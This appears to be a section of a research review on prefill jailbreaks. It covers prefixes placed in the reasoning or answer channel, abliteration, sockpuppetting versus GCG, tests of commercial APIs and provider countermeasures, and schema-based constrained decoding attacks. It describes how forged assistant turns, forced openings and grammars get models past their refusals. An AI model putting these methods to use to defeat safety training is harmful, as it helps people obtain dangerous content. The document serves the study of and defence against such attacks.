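For most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefix at the start of the reasoning channel. When attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded, the harmful material typically appeared in that channel, often as orderly instructions or working code, and the final answer was then often a refusal. The researchers still counted these cases as successes because the harmful material was usually well organised. Judging only the final answers would have produced lower success rates.

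GPT-OSS behaved differently. When the researchers put the prefix in the 120B model's reasoning channel, the any-strategy ASR was 25.1%. The model usually went on to explain why it should not answer and then refused. When they left the reasoning channel empty and put the prefix in the final answer, the ASR rose to 100% on the 120B model and 99.4% on the 20B model. Harmful replies averaged 1,754 tokens.

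Part of this increase came from skipping the reasoning. With the reasoning channel empty and no other prefix, 115 attempts on the 120B model worked for 29.6% of requests, compared with 0.6% when it could reason. The size of the difference also depends on the judge. With a prefix in the reasoning channel, the success rate was 40.2% according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 84.4% according to Qwen3Guard alone. When the attack skipped the reasoning, the rate was 100% with either judge.

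Reasoning did not protect every model. Without a prefix, 115 attempts on DeepSeek-R1 671B worked for 83.2% of requests when it reasoned and only 14.0% when it did not. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 65.9% and 8.9%. Harmful text in the reasoning itself may account for much of this, because it counted as a success. Prefixes placed after the skipped reasoning still raised the any-strategy ASR above 90% on both models. (Brůna and colleagues examined the two channels with a factorial design.)

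OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both models resist known jailbreak prompts about as well as the company's o4-mini. Those tests change the user's message, so they don't measure what happens when someone writes part of the model's reply or removes its reasoning.

### Lost ability and the accuracy of harmful answers

Struppek and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B became worse at mathematics when prefilling made it skip its reasoning. The model normally scores 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, but nearly every prefill strategy lowered that score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The loss was 17.4 points for imitated system messages, 33.9 for announced instructions and 37.7 for invented citations. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points from a baseline of 70.3%. The two Qwen3-Next models, whose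 reasoning the attack did not remove, lost little or nothing on mathematics under most strategies.

A prefix tailored to GPT-OSS avoided most of the loss. The researchers studied how the model began its reasoning on borderline requests outside the test set, then wrote a prefix that imitated this safety check but concluded that the request was acceptable. Its ASR was 92.2%, and harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens. The mathematics score fell by 4.8 points and the GPQA score by 4.1. A similar prefix for Qwen3-Next Thinking had an ASR of 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. Ending the reasoning straight after the prefix raised the ASR to 83.8%.

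These losses matter because nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect that most were, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but checking would have required sensitive expertise. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) offers a way to measure the problem indirectly. If $U_{\text{base}}$ is a model's accuracy before it learns to refuse and $U_{\text{jail}}$ its accuracy when a jailbreak succeeds, the tax is the share of accuracy lost:

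$$\text{JTax} = \frac{U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}$$

A similar calculation for GPT-OSS's mathematics scores gives losses of 18% to 39% for the three most successful strategies and 5% for the tailored prefix. These losses are probably larger than those for many of the harmful requests, which call for facts more than long reasoning. They may be closer to the losses for technically complex requests, which the study did not include.

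More capable models may lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and finds that the loss shrinks as the models improve, with almost none for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The tests used harmless biology questions as a proxy and covered only one family of closed models, so they support Struppek and colleagues' expectation only indirectly.

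### Comparison with models whose weights have been edited

Abliteration is the usual way to stop a model from refusing requests by editing its weights. It finds the direction in which the model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then removes that direction from the weights. Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged, so the question is whether it can suppress refusals as effectively.

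Struppek and colleagues tested publicly available abliterated versions of three models without a prefix, making five attempts per request. The attack success rates were 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers describe these as roughly equal to the prefill results with every strategy available (100%, 97.2% and 75.4%), but those results come from 115 attempts. With five attempts, the best prefix strategy reached 90.5%, 87.2% and 32.4%, lower than the abliterated version in all three cases. Only the tailored prefix with shortened reasoning, at 83.8%, beat the abliterated version of Qwen3-Next Thinking.

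The team also used GPT-5.2 to compare the prefilled replies with the abliterated model's replies for clarity, completeness and depth. GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled replies better in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the abliterated model's replies better in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers had selected the reply with the highest harmfulness score for each request, favouring longer ones. This gave prefilling an advantage, because they had up to 115 prefilled replies to choose from and only five from the abliterated model. The Qwen3-Next results are therefore stronger evidence for abliteration than the GPT-OSS result is for prefilling.

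*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found a much wider gap on Llama-3.1-8B. One fixed, generic prefix raised the ASR on AdvBench from 5% to 10%, while abliteration raised it to 97%. The number of attempts again differed, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 ways of editing the weights and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Abliteration lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.0% to 67.0%.

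The two methods can also reinforce each other. For the 3B Llama model on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, the prefix alone gave 37%, abliteration alone 59%, and the combination 89%.

### Three prefixes against a gradient search

In *Sockpuppetting*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested how well an attacker could do with very little effort. Each AdvBench request comes with a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. They used this sentence as a prefix, made two more versions that differed only in formatting or presentation, and counted a request as broken if any of the three worked. On 100 requests, the ASRs were 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests.

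Small changes in form sometimes had a large effect. On Qwen3-8B, the standard sentence worked for 61% of requests, and one reformatted version worked for 98%. None of the three models normally begins a reply with the standard opening word, even for harmless requests, so an opening closer to a model's usual style might work better.

The experiment compared the prefill attack with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known search method. GCG adds a string to the user's message and, over hundreds of steps, uses the model's gradients to find token changes that make an agreeing reply more likely. A prefill attack directly supplies the agreeing words that GCG tries to induce. The prefill experiment took about 7 hours on an A100 GPU for all three models, including judging. GCG took about 64 hours, and on Gemma and Llama it did little better than no attack.

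That GCG result is unusually weak. Other researchers have reported GCG success rates of 23.7% to 88% on Llama-2-7B. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis stopped the search early when it made no progress, used different settings from the original, and tested newer models, which may have been trained to resist this attack. They therefore present the gap in success rates as relative to their own version of GCG. The difference in compute is more convincing, and Vega and colleagues found a similar difference in 2023.

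"Sockpuppetting" combines the two methods: a gradient search finds a single string that starts the assistant's turn for every request. (TrendAI software developer Do uses the word for ordinary prefilling, following the paper's first version.) The most thorough version succeeded for 71% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, up to 64 points more than a GCG string in the user's message. On Gemma-7B it succeeded for 31%, more than the three simple prefixes did.

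The location of the string may explain only part of the gain, because the two searches also used different sentences of agreement as targets. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis gave both searches the same target, the lead disappeared on Gemma. For Llama, they report in the main text that the two methods perform nearly equally with the same target, but in the appendix that changing the target had almost no effect on GCG, which would leave the large gap in place. The search for sockpuppetting strings also took about 119 hours, and on Llama and Qwen the resulting strings still did worse than the best simple prefix.

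Gemma-7B's resistance seems to come from its ability to refuse after it has started to agree. It often continued the agreeing sentence for a few words and then refused, even when the result read oddly. Shallow alignment lacks this kind of recovery. Struppek and colleagues did not test any Gemma models as targets, so their 50 models do not include the one that resisted best here.

These results come from one run per request and one automatic judge. Many of the 100 requests are also similar to one another. According to *The AI Safety Illusion*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, more than 70% of AdvBench's prompts have a similarity score above 0.9 in pairwise comparisons. However, the combined ASRs on all 520 requests were similar to those on the 100, at 26.9% for Gemma and 87.7% for Llama.

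### Different success rates for the same model

Three of the studies attacked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and their results range from 10% to 98.3%.

| Study | Prefix | Attempts per request | Requests | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | One generic prefix for all requests | 1 | AdvBench | 10 |
| Dotsinski and Eustratiadis | Agreement that restates the request | 1 | AdvBench | 77.1 |
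| Dotsinski and Eustratiadis | Three versions of that agreement | 3 | AdvBench | 87.7 |
| Struppek and colleagues | Best of 23 strategies | 5 | ClearHarm | 93.3 |
| Struppek and colleagues | All 23 strategies | 115 | ClearHarm | 98.3 |

The first two rows use the same model, the same source of requests and a single attempt. The judges differ, but the wording of the prefix is the most obvious explanation for the jump from 10% to 77.1%. Struppek and colleagues also found that request-specific affirmations work much better than generic ones. The last two rows also use more attempts and a different test set. Even without a prefix, Struppek and colleagues measured an ASR of 67.0% for this model in five attempts, while Kuo and colleagues measured 5% in one.

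A developer who tried only the generic prefix could conclude that Llama-3.1-8B is fairly resistant to prefilling. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis therefore recommend testing any defence against a range of prefixes.

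## Tests of commercial services and what providers changed

A prefill attack on a commercial service can work only if the interface lets the client write the start of the reply and the model continues it. People who run an open-weight model themselves can always write the start of the reply, but customers of Google or OpenAI can do so only if the company allows it. A low success rate on a commercial service can therefore mean either that the model resisted the attack or that the prefix never reached the model.

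Closed models have been targets since at least 2024, when Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling against Claude in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. By 2025, optimised prefixes had reached success rates of up to 99.82% on AdvBench against some models, and adding a prefix could make an existing jailbreak much more effective.

### Prefixes and planted reasoning on three services

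In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues published a controlled test of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, using the companies' own APIs. They sent each model 100 AdvBench requests under six conditions, for 1,800 cases in all. The conditions combined three choices of prefix (none, a fixed phrase of eager agreement, or an agreement that restates the request) with two choices of reasoning (none, or a planted plan for carrying out the request). Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an uncensored model, wrote a separate plan for each request. The researchers ended every plan with the same sentence to discourage the target from reasoning further.

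The researchers put the plan in the editable reasoning field of DeepSeek's API. Google and Anthropic offer no such field, so for Gemini and Claude the researchers put the plan at the start of the answer, between tags that imitate a reasoning block. Therefore, only the DeepSeek results test the reasoning channel itself.

The table gives the attack success rates (%).

| Supplied text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
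|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed prefix | 78 | 19 | 1 |
| Request-specific prefix | 83 | 56 | 1 |
| Planted reasoning only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and fixed prefix | 99 | 65 | 1 |
| Reasoning and request-specific prefix | 97 | 76 | 0 |

Planted reasoning had no effect by itself, but it made both prefixes more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest gain was 46 percentage points, for the fixed prefix on DeepSeek. The request-specific prefix beat the fixed one by 37 points on DeepSeek without planted reasoning. Adding it reduced that lead to 11 points, perhaps because the reasoning had already established the subject.

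The researchers had expected a model with an exposed reasoning field to resist prefixes better, because it might reconsider before answering. DeepSeek did resist better than Gemini, but it also produced the most partial successes (22% with the fixed prefix), in which it began a harmful answer and then broke off. The comparison can't establish that the reasoning field made the difference, because it covers only two models and they also differ in safety training. Google's API leaves safety filters off by default for the Gemini 3 family, so the Gemini column shows how the model behaves without them.

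DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge, so it graded its own replies as well as the other models'. One of the researchers regraded 100 of the DeepSeek replies by hand and gave 92 of them the same grade. The researchers did not do this check for Gemini or Claude.

### Why planted reasoning needed a prefix

Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to where the planted text stops. The plan ends with a complete sentence, so many continuations are plausible, including the refusals the model learned in safety training. The prefixes stop mid-sentence, and nearly every grammatical continuation complies with the request.

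They did not measure token probabilities, but their success rates fit this account. With the planted reasoning $r$ added, the earlier chain-rule sum over openings $o$ becomes

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid x, r) = \sum_o P_M(o \mid x, r)\, P_M(\text{harm} \mid x, r, o)$$

On DeepSeek, the second factor was 0.65 when the researchers supplied the fixed opening. When they supplied only the plan, none of 100 attempts succeeded, so the whole sum is unlikely to exceed 3%. If other agreeing openings lead to harm about as often as the fixed one, DeepSeek probably began its answer with one at most about 5% of the time, because $0.03 / 0.65 \approx 0.046$. The plan hardly affected how the model began its answer, but it made the model much more likely to continue an agreement that the researchers had begun.

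Cutting the planted reasoning off in mid-sentence would be a direct test of the explanation, and the study has no such condition.

A model could easily produce this null result and still fail Struppek and colleagues' test, in which prefixes in the reasoning channel broke Kimi-K2-Thinking on every request. They supplied only the start of the reasoning, let the model write the rest, and counted harmful material in that reasoning as a success. In the newer study, the plan was already complete when the model took over, and the planted text did not count as a success.

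### Claude Haiku 4.5

Across the five attack conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave three fully harmful replies in 500. With planted reasoning and the fixed prefix, another 8% of its replies were partial successes. Brůna and colleagues take this as evidence that a provider can fix the weakness. They point out that Anthropic says it evaluates susceptibility to prefills, although the document they cite is the system card for a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also suggest that recent Claude models may be better at noticing when someone has altered the conversation.

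The test cannot show how much of the resistance comes from the model. Anthropic's safeguards are always on, while Google's were off, so the test compares whole services. The imitation reasoning tags may also mean little to Claude.

The attack was also mild compared with those in the open-weight experiments. It used two kinds of prefix and one attempt per request, compared with up to 115 attempts in Struppek and colleagues' study. A persistent attacker might therefore succeed more often against a model that showed a 1% rate in this test. Even so, the same two kinds of prefix worked for about four in five requests on Gemini.

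### A security firm's much lower figures

*Sockpuppeting*, an article by Do for the security firm TrendAI, reports success rates between 0.5% and 15.7% on the seven models that accepted a prefix. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%, Qwen3-32B at 3.3% and Gemma 3 4B at 3.1%. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

The gap between these rates and the 78% to 99% on Gemini 3 is probably too large to come mainly from differences between the models. Struppek and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, one of the models in TrendAI's test. In their study, prefixes placed after skipped reasoning broke it on more than 90% of requests, counting all 115 attempts.

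One difference is how TrendAI counts. It used 14 variants of the attack and reports the share of all 420 attempts that succeeded, so the variants that failed pull the figure down. Suppose the 420 attempts are 30 prompts with 14 variants each. The 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could all come from five prompts, since $66/14 \approx 4.7$, or they could include at least one for each of the 30. Counted per prompt, as Struppek and colleagues count, the same data could mean anything from 17% to 100%. (The article itself describes 30 prompts for each of two objectives, which would make 840 attempts, and it says that the firm tested 11 models but lists ten.)

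The requests also differ. TrendAI tried to do two things: obtain malicious code and make the model reveal its system prompt. AdvBench covers a wider range of harmful requests, and revealing a system prompt is a different kind of failure from giving harmful advice.

The article also does not explain how the scanning software decided that an attempt had succeeded. One of its examples of malicious code is a one-line script that makes a web page display a message, which is a standard classroom demonstration of a security flaw. Another reply revealed the real system prompt but added configuration details that the model had made up. Without a stated scoring rule, it is hard to know whether the software overcounted or undercounted successes. The article gives no baseline without a prefix, so some attempts might have succeeded anyway.

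Most of the successful attempts combined an opening for the assistant's reply with earlier turns, forged by the client, in which the assistant agreed to be an "unrestricted research assistant" or to enter a debug mode. Such forged turns can work even when the last message comes from the user, so TrendAI's rates do not isolate the effect of the opening.

The firm credits ordinary instruction training with some protection because attacks succeeded nearly five times as often on Qwen3-32B, which it calls a base model, as on Qwen3-30B-instruct. The counts were 14 successes and 3, on models of different sizes. Struppek and colleagues' reasoning results for Qwen3-32B also suggest that it is not a base model in the usual sense.

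### Why GPT-4o appears on TrendAI's list

TrendAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini among the vulnerable models. It says that OpenAI's own API blocks prefilling, but it reached GPT-4o through a proxy to Microsoft's Azure cloud and reports that this route accepted a supplied assistant turn. Brůna and colleagues, who did not attack an OpenAI model, also say that OpenAI's two main endpoints ignore a supplied assistant turn and generate a new response.

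A service may accept a final assistant message without continuing it. Its software can add the token that closes the message and open a new assistant turn. The model then processes the message as a short, odd earlier reply and writes a new one from the beginning. In this case, the client has forged a turn in the history but has not prefilled the new reply.

TrendAI's example suggests that this happened with GPT-4o. The supplied prefix opened a JSON object and its first field. A true continuation would have filled in that field, but GPT-4o began a second object with a different field name. Gemini's sample reply reads naturally as a continuation. One example cannot establish what the proxy did, and a model can also restart in the middle of its own turn. The article's remark that models on Azure "may backtrack" would fit either explanation.

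All the basic prefixes failed on GPT-4o. The six successful attempts used variants that also changed the user's message, for instance by presenting the request as a formatting exercise, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o is vulnerable to prefilling and do not contradict the claim about OpenAI's own endpoints.

OpenAI does not offer prefilling. TrendAI quotes an OpenAI engineer who explained to developers on the company's forum that the feature is useful but "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training."

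### Which services continue a supplied opening

Anthropic allowed prefilling for years and then withdrew it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards, and Claude Mythos Preview, return an error if the last message is a partial assistant reply. Support for prefilling varies among other providers, and sometimes between one provider's interfaces. The table's entries for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek are based on what researchers reported in 2026.

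| Service | What happens to a final assistant message | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own endpoints | Ignored; the model starts afresh | Brůna and colleagues |
| GPT-4o on Azure, through a proxy | Accepted, perhaps not continued | TrendAI |
| Gemini 3, native endpoint | Not accepted | Brůna and colleagues |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible endpoint | Continued | Brůna and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4, beta endpoint | Continued; reasoning also editable | Brůna and colleagues |
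| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Continued | Brůna and colleagues |
| Claude 4.6 and later | Rejected with an error | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon Bedrock | Rejected with an error | TrendAI |

Google stopped accepting prefills on its native Gemini 3 endpoint, but a second endpoint still continued prefilled assistant messages. This second endpoint imitates OpenAI's format so that programmers can switch to Gemini without rewriting their software. Brůna and colleagues used it for their whole Gemini test, so the highest rates in their study came through an interface that Google may have overlooked. They reported the vulnerability to the affected providers on 20 May 2026.

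The Bedrock entry shows how much a model's vulnerability depends on the interface. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B had a 0% success rate in TrendAI's test because Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, rejected every request. When Struppek and colleagues ran the same models themselves, prefixes worked for nearly every request. A company that moved either model from Bedrock to its own servers would lose this protection, because popular inference servers such as Ollama and vLLM do not check the order of messages by default.

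### The removal of prefill from Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It also applied to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models, except Haiku, the smallest, which accepted prefills until version 5.5 in October. Haiku 4.5 is the only model in Anthropic's current prompting guide that is older than the change. It was the most resistant of the older Claude models and did very well in Brůna and colleagues' test, so it may have needed the restriction least.

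Anthropic's stated reason in the guide is that its models now follow instructions well enough to make prefilling unnecessary for most of its uses. The guide does not mention attacks, though safety may still have influenced the decision. There may also have been a technical reason, since Anthropic's earlier prefilling guide allowed the feature only with extended thinking switched off, and thinking cannot be switched off in several of the newest models.

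The removal applies only to the last message, so programmers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. It also seems to apply on Google's Vertex AI, where Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all of TrendAI's attempts.

### Signed reasoning blocks

Claude's reasoning has had more protection than its answers. When Claude thinks before answering, the API returns the reasoning in a thinking block, separate from the answer. The client has to send the block back for Claude to use that reasoning in a later turn, for example after a tool returns a result. This would give the client a chance to rewrite the reasoning.

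According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, part of the manual for Claude on Amazon's cloud, the API encrypts Claude's full reasoning and returns it in the signature field of a thinking block. When the client sends the block back, the API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. The client can store and return the encrypted text but cannot write a valid replacement. Anthropic's release notes state that, by default, the first Claude 4 models put only a summary in the readable part of the block, and that several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, leave it empty unless the programmer asks for a summary. The client may therefore never see the full reasoning.

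An attacker therefore cannot insert a plan into Claude's reasoning channel, as Brůna and colleagues did with DeepSeek's. With Claude, they had to put the plan in the answer. In AWS's sample response, the thinking block has a signature but the text block after it does not.

This kind of signature shows that Claude wrote a block of reasoning, but not which conversation it came from. Someone could therefore take genuine reasoning, change the question that prompted it, and send both back.

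### The 2026 check on what comes before a block

Anthropic began to close that gap on 1 September 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article, says that the API now verifies that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Let $c_j$ be everything that stood before block $j$ when Claude wrote it, and $c'_j$ what the client puts before that block in a later request. Claude may use the block only if

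$$c'_j = c_j$$

Suppose a user asks who won the World Cup, Claude thinks and answers, and the user then asks who scored in the final. If the client sends everything back unchanged and adds the new question at the end, the check succeeds. If the client changes the first question to one about the Olympics but keeps the thinking block, the API returns an error. The programmer can instead have the API discard the block, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning.

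Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. It explains that a user could edit the text before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it, and that distillers were doing this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic also argues that the copied models would lack its safeguards against misuse, but it does not present the check as a defence against jailbreaks.

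The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw most of the abuse in new accounts. Older accounts can opt in. If they don't, a block that fails the check still reaches the model unchanged, according to Anthropic's release notes.

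Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that each model can read only certain other models' blocks, and that the API drops any blocks the model cannot read. Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Anthropic says this account restriction helps protect private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

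The check may not apply to programmers who use a model through an intermediary. OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models through one interface, and its *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* says that edits which would cause an error on Anthropic's API succeed on OpenRouter's. The guide does not explain why, but this would happen if OpenRouter's account with Anthropic were older than the cut-off date. If so, the exemption should not extend to Fable 5.2, for which account age no longer matters.

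### Whether ordinary assistant text is authenticated

Neither the signature nor the newer check establishes who wrote the assistant's ordinary text. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, a programmer can include a turn from another company's model by adding it as text at the end of the conversation, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. The API therefore supports assistant messages that Claude did not write.

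The check protects some of this text from later changes. If a client adds a forged assistant message and Claude then thinks before answering the user's next question, the forged message becomes part of what precedes the new thinking block. If the client later alters that message and sends the block back, the check fails. But passing the check only shows that the message was there when Claude produced the block, so an attacker who forges the message at the outset and never changes it passes every time.

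An attacker can also avoid the check by deleting the thinking blocks. Claude then receives the edited conversation without its earlier reasoning, but that loss matters little for a jailbreak. The same happens when the programmer has the API discard blocks that fail the check.

Brůna and colleagues describe no comparable protection for DeepSeek's editable field. They did not test any Claude model that has the newer check, so its effect on jailbreaks can't be determined from their results. The effect is probably small, given how the check works. Removing prefill blocks the attack they used far more directly.

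### What developers lost and what replaced it

Most programmers who used prefills were not attacking models, and Anthropic's guide offers a substitute for each common use. For JSON and other fixed formats, it recommends structured outputs, which left beta for several Claude models a week before Opus 4.6 was released. Structured outputs carry their own risks because they restrict which tokens the model can choose. To classify text, the programmer can define a tool whose input must be one of the permitted labels. To avoid an introduction such as "Here is the summary", the guide suggests telling the model not to write one and deleting it if it still appears.

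The substitutes for prefilling are weaker when the output is free text. With a prefill, a program could resume an interrupted reply at the exact word where it stopped. Anthropic now suggests quoting the end of the interrupted reply in a new user message and asking Claude to continue from there. Claude will usually do so, but it may repeat itself or add a sentence first. Programmers who used prefills to remind Claude of its role in a long conversation now have to put the reminder in a user message or supply it through a tool.

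Anthropic says that programmers who used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals should now need only clear wording, because Claude judges better when to refuse. That is reasonable if refusals are better calibrated. But these programmers have lost their means of overriding mistaken refusals, since any method that does this would also override correct ones.

Some software broke even though its programmers never meant to prefill anything. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes malformed requests and silent failures whenever a conversation ended with an assistant turn. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, fixed this in April by automatically adding a user message at the end. A compatibility layer could instead turn the old prefix into an instruction to begin the response with the same words. Existing code would run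 again, but the model might not follow the instruction.

The check on thinking blocks caused different problems. Many agents replace early turns with a summary to shorten a long conversation, or insert reminders and change the available tools partway through, and any of these changes can alter the content before a block. Anthropic now offers a feature that summarises old turns on its side and another that adds or removes tools without editing the history. Developers can also discard the affected blocks, but Anthropic advises against this as a long-term solution because Claude may then produce many more tokens.

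Anthropic has also removed other controls over how newer Claude models produce a reply. Its release notes show that several models reject changes to temperature and related sampling settings. From Fable 5.1 onwards, programmers also cannot force the model to call a particular tool. OpenRouter explains that on models that always think, forcing a tool call made the model skip its thinking and put its working into the tool's input. Neither company describes this as a safety measure, but skipping the reasoning was what made GPT-OSS so easy to break in Struppek and colleagues' experiments.

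## Grammars, decoding settings and forged turns as indirect routes

A service that rejects a prefilled reply may still let clients shape the reply in other ways. Many services accept a grammar that restricts the reply's format, and some let clients change the sampling settings, which control how the software picks tokens. An attacker can also write text that looks like an earlier assistant turn. These routes give very different amounts of control. A grammar can force exact words, a sampling setting only changes how likely each token is to be picked, and a forged turn works only if the model continues from it.

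### How a schema forces words into a reply

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, give a harmless example of a schema, with one field for a city, which must be text, and one for a temperature, which must be a number. When a model answers a question about the weather under this schema, the software works out before each step which tokens could still lead to a valid result. At first it allows only an opening brace, then only the characters that spell the field name "city", then any text, and so on. It blocks a token by setting its score to minus infinity. If $m_t(v)$ is 1 when the grammar allows token $v$ at step $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, the new probabilities are

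$$P_G(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{m_t(v)\,P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{u} m_t(u)\,P_M(u \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Schemas can also limit a field to a list of permitted values, which is useful for classification. Suppose the list for the city field contains only "Paris", and the user asks about Rome. The decoder then allows only tokens that spell "Paris" in that field. When just one token is allowed, renormalization raises its probability to 1, however low it was before. If a free-text comment field follows, the model writes the comment with "Paris" already in its reply, just as if the client had prefilled it.

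A schema can control more of the reply than a prefill can, because it can alternate fixed and free text throughout. It also blocks the end-of-turn token until every required field is complete, so the model can't stop early. But a free-text field allows any words, so the model can still refuse there.

### Attacks through the schema

Zhang and colleagues, who presented their work at the security conference CCS in 2026, call this use of a grammar a constrained decoding attack. They distinguish the data plane (the prompt and the reply) from the control plane (the formatting constraints). Most safety filters check the data plane. In the simplest version of the attack, the prompt is harmless, but the schema has two fields whose only permitted values are the harmful request and an agreeing opening. The model then fills in a free field.

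The tests covered 13 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, this version succeeded on an average of 95.8% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with about 21% for direct requests. JBShield is a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in how a model processes the prompt. It cut the success rates of five prompt-based jailbreaks to below 1% on Llama-3.1-8B but had no effect on the schema attack.

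Results from one model, Phi-3.5-MoE, suggest that the JSON format itself also weakens refusals. The model refused a direct request with a probability of nearly 100%, and requiring JSON alone cut this by about half. Adding the forced values eliminated direct refusals, although other safe continuations were still likely.

The simple version is easy to detect because the schema openly contains the harmful request. When Zhang and colleagues had the classifier Llama Guard 3 check the schema, the average success rate fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. Another version splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither looks harmful by itself, and it still succeeded 75.8% of the time on GPT-4o against a guard that read both together. On the four flagship models, with no check on the schema, the split version's average success rate over the five benchmarks ranged from 94.3% for GPT-5 to 99.5%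 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Checking the schema alone lowered the range only to 92.7–97.8%.

These very high figures are for an attack that forces an opening and also divides the request into two parts, which the model has to combine. Weaker models often fail to do so. On Llama-3-8B, the divided version succeeded for only 24% of requests, compared with 84% for the simple version. The main experiments also don't test the same divided request without constrained decoding, so they can't separate the effect of blocking tokens from that of hiding the request.

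The 75.8% figure is also an estimate. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a guard detected the attack and then calculated

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{guarded}} = (1 - \text{detection rate}) \times \text{ASR}_{\text{unguarded}}$$

This assumes that the guard catches working and failing attacks equally often, which matters little here because nearly every unguarded attempt worked. The guard used GPT-4o and detected 24.2% of attacks. Llama Guard detected slightly more, 28.6%, when it read both parts, which would leave a success rate of about 71%.

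### Defences for constrained decoding

Of the defences that Zhang and colleagues propose, the one that needs the least computation is a set of simple rules that flag suspicious schemas, such as those that contain a lot of fixed text or don't match the prompt, but legitimate schemas can also look like this. Using a language model to read the schema works well against the simple attack but badly against the divided one. Checking the finished reply is slower. A more basic problem is that a schema can make a harmful answer look like part of a safety audit, which legitimately quotes harmful questions and answers.

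Another option is to train the model to stop when it starts producing something harmful. Circuit breakers do this by disrupting the model's internal representations when they become harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers on 50 AdvBench requests. The defence cut the success rate of a strong prompt-based jailbreak from 82% to 6% and that of the simple schema attack from 84% to 32%, but it cut the success rate of the two attacks combined only from 94% to 78%. It did not make the model worse at filling in ordinary schemas.

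The drop from 84% to 32% doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that safety training alone can't stop this kind of attack. Training can't prevent the forced words, but it can affect what the model writes after them, which is usually the harmful part.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest changing the decoder so that a grammar can never block certain tokens, such as those that begin a refusal or a special token that marks the output as unsafe. This change would address the cause most directly, but they did not test it. It would also weaken the guarantee that makes constrained decoding useful, because software written to read a city and a temperature would sometimes receive a refusal and have to handle it.

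The study left out Claude because Anthropic's public API did not then offer constrained decoding from a JSON schema. Anthropic launched the feature as a public beta in November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025), and its current guide, *Structured outputs*, confirms that it works through constrained decoding. Clients can therefore still supply a schema to models that no longer accept a prefill, which Anthropic says include Claude Opus 5.5. How well Claude resists the attack has not yet been tested.

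### Temperature and token biases

Sampling settings change the odds of each token without dictating the text. Let $z_v$ be the model's raw score for token $v$, $T$ the temperature and $b_v$ a bias that the client adds to that token. A typical service then samples in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{z_v + b_v}{T}\right)$$

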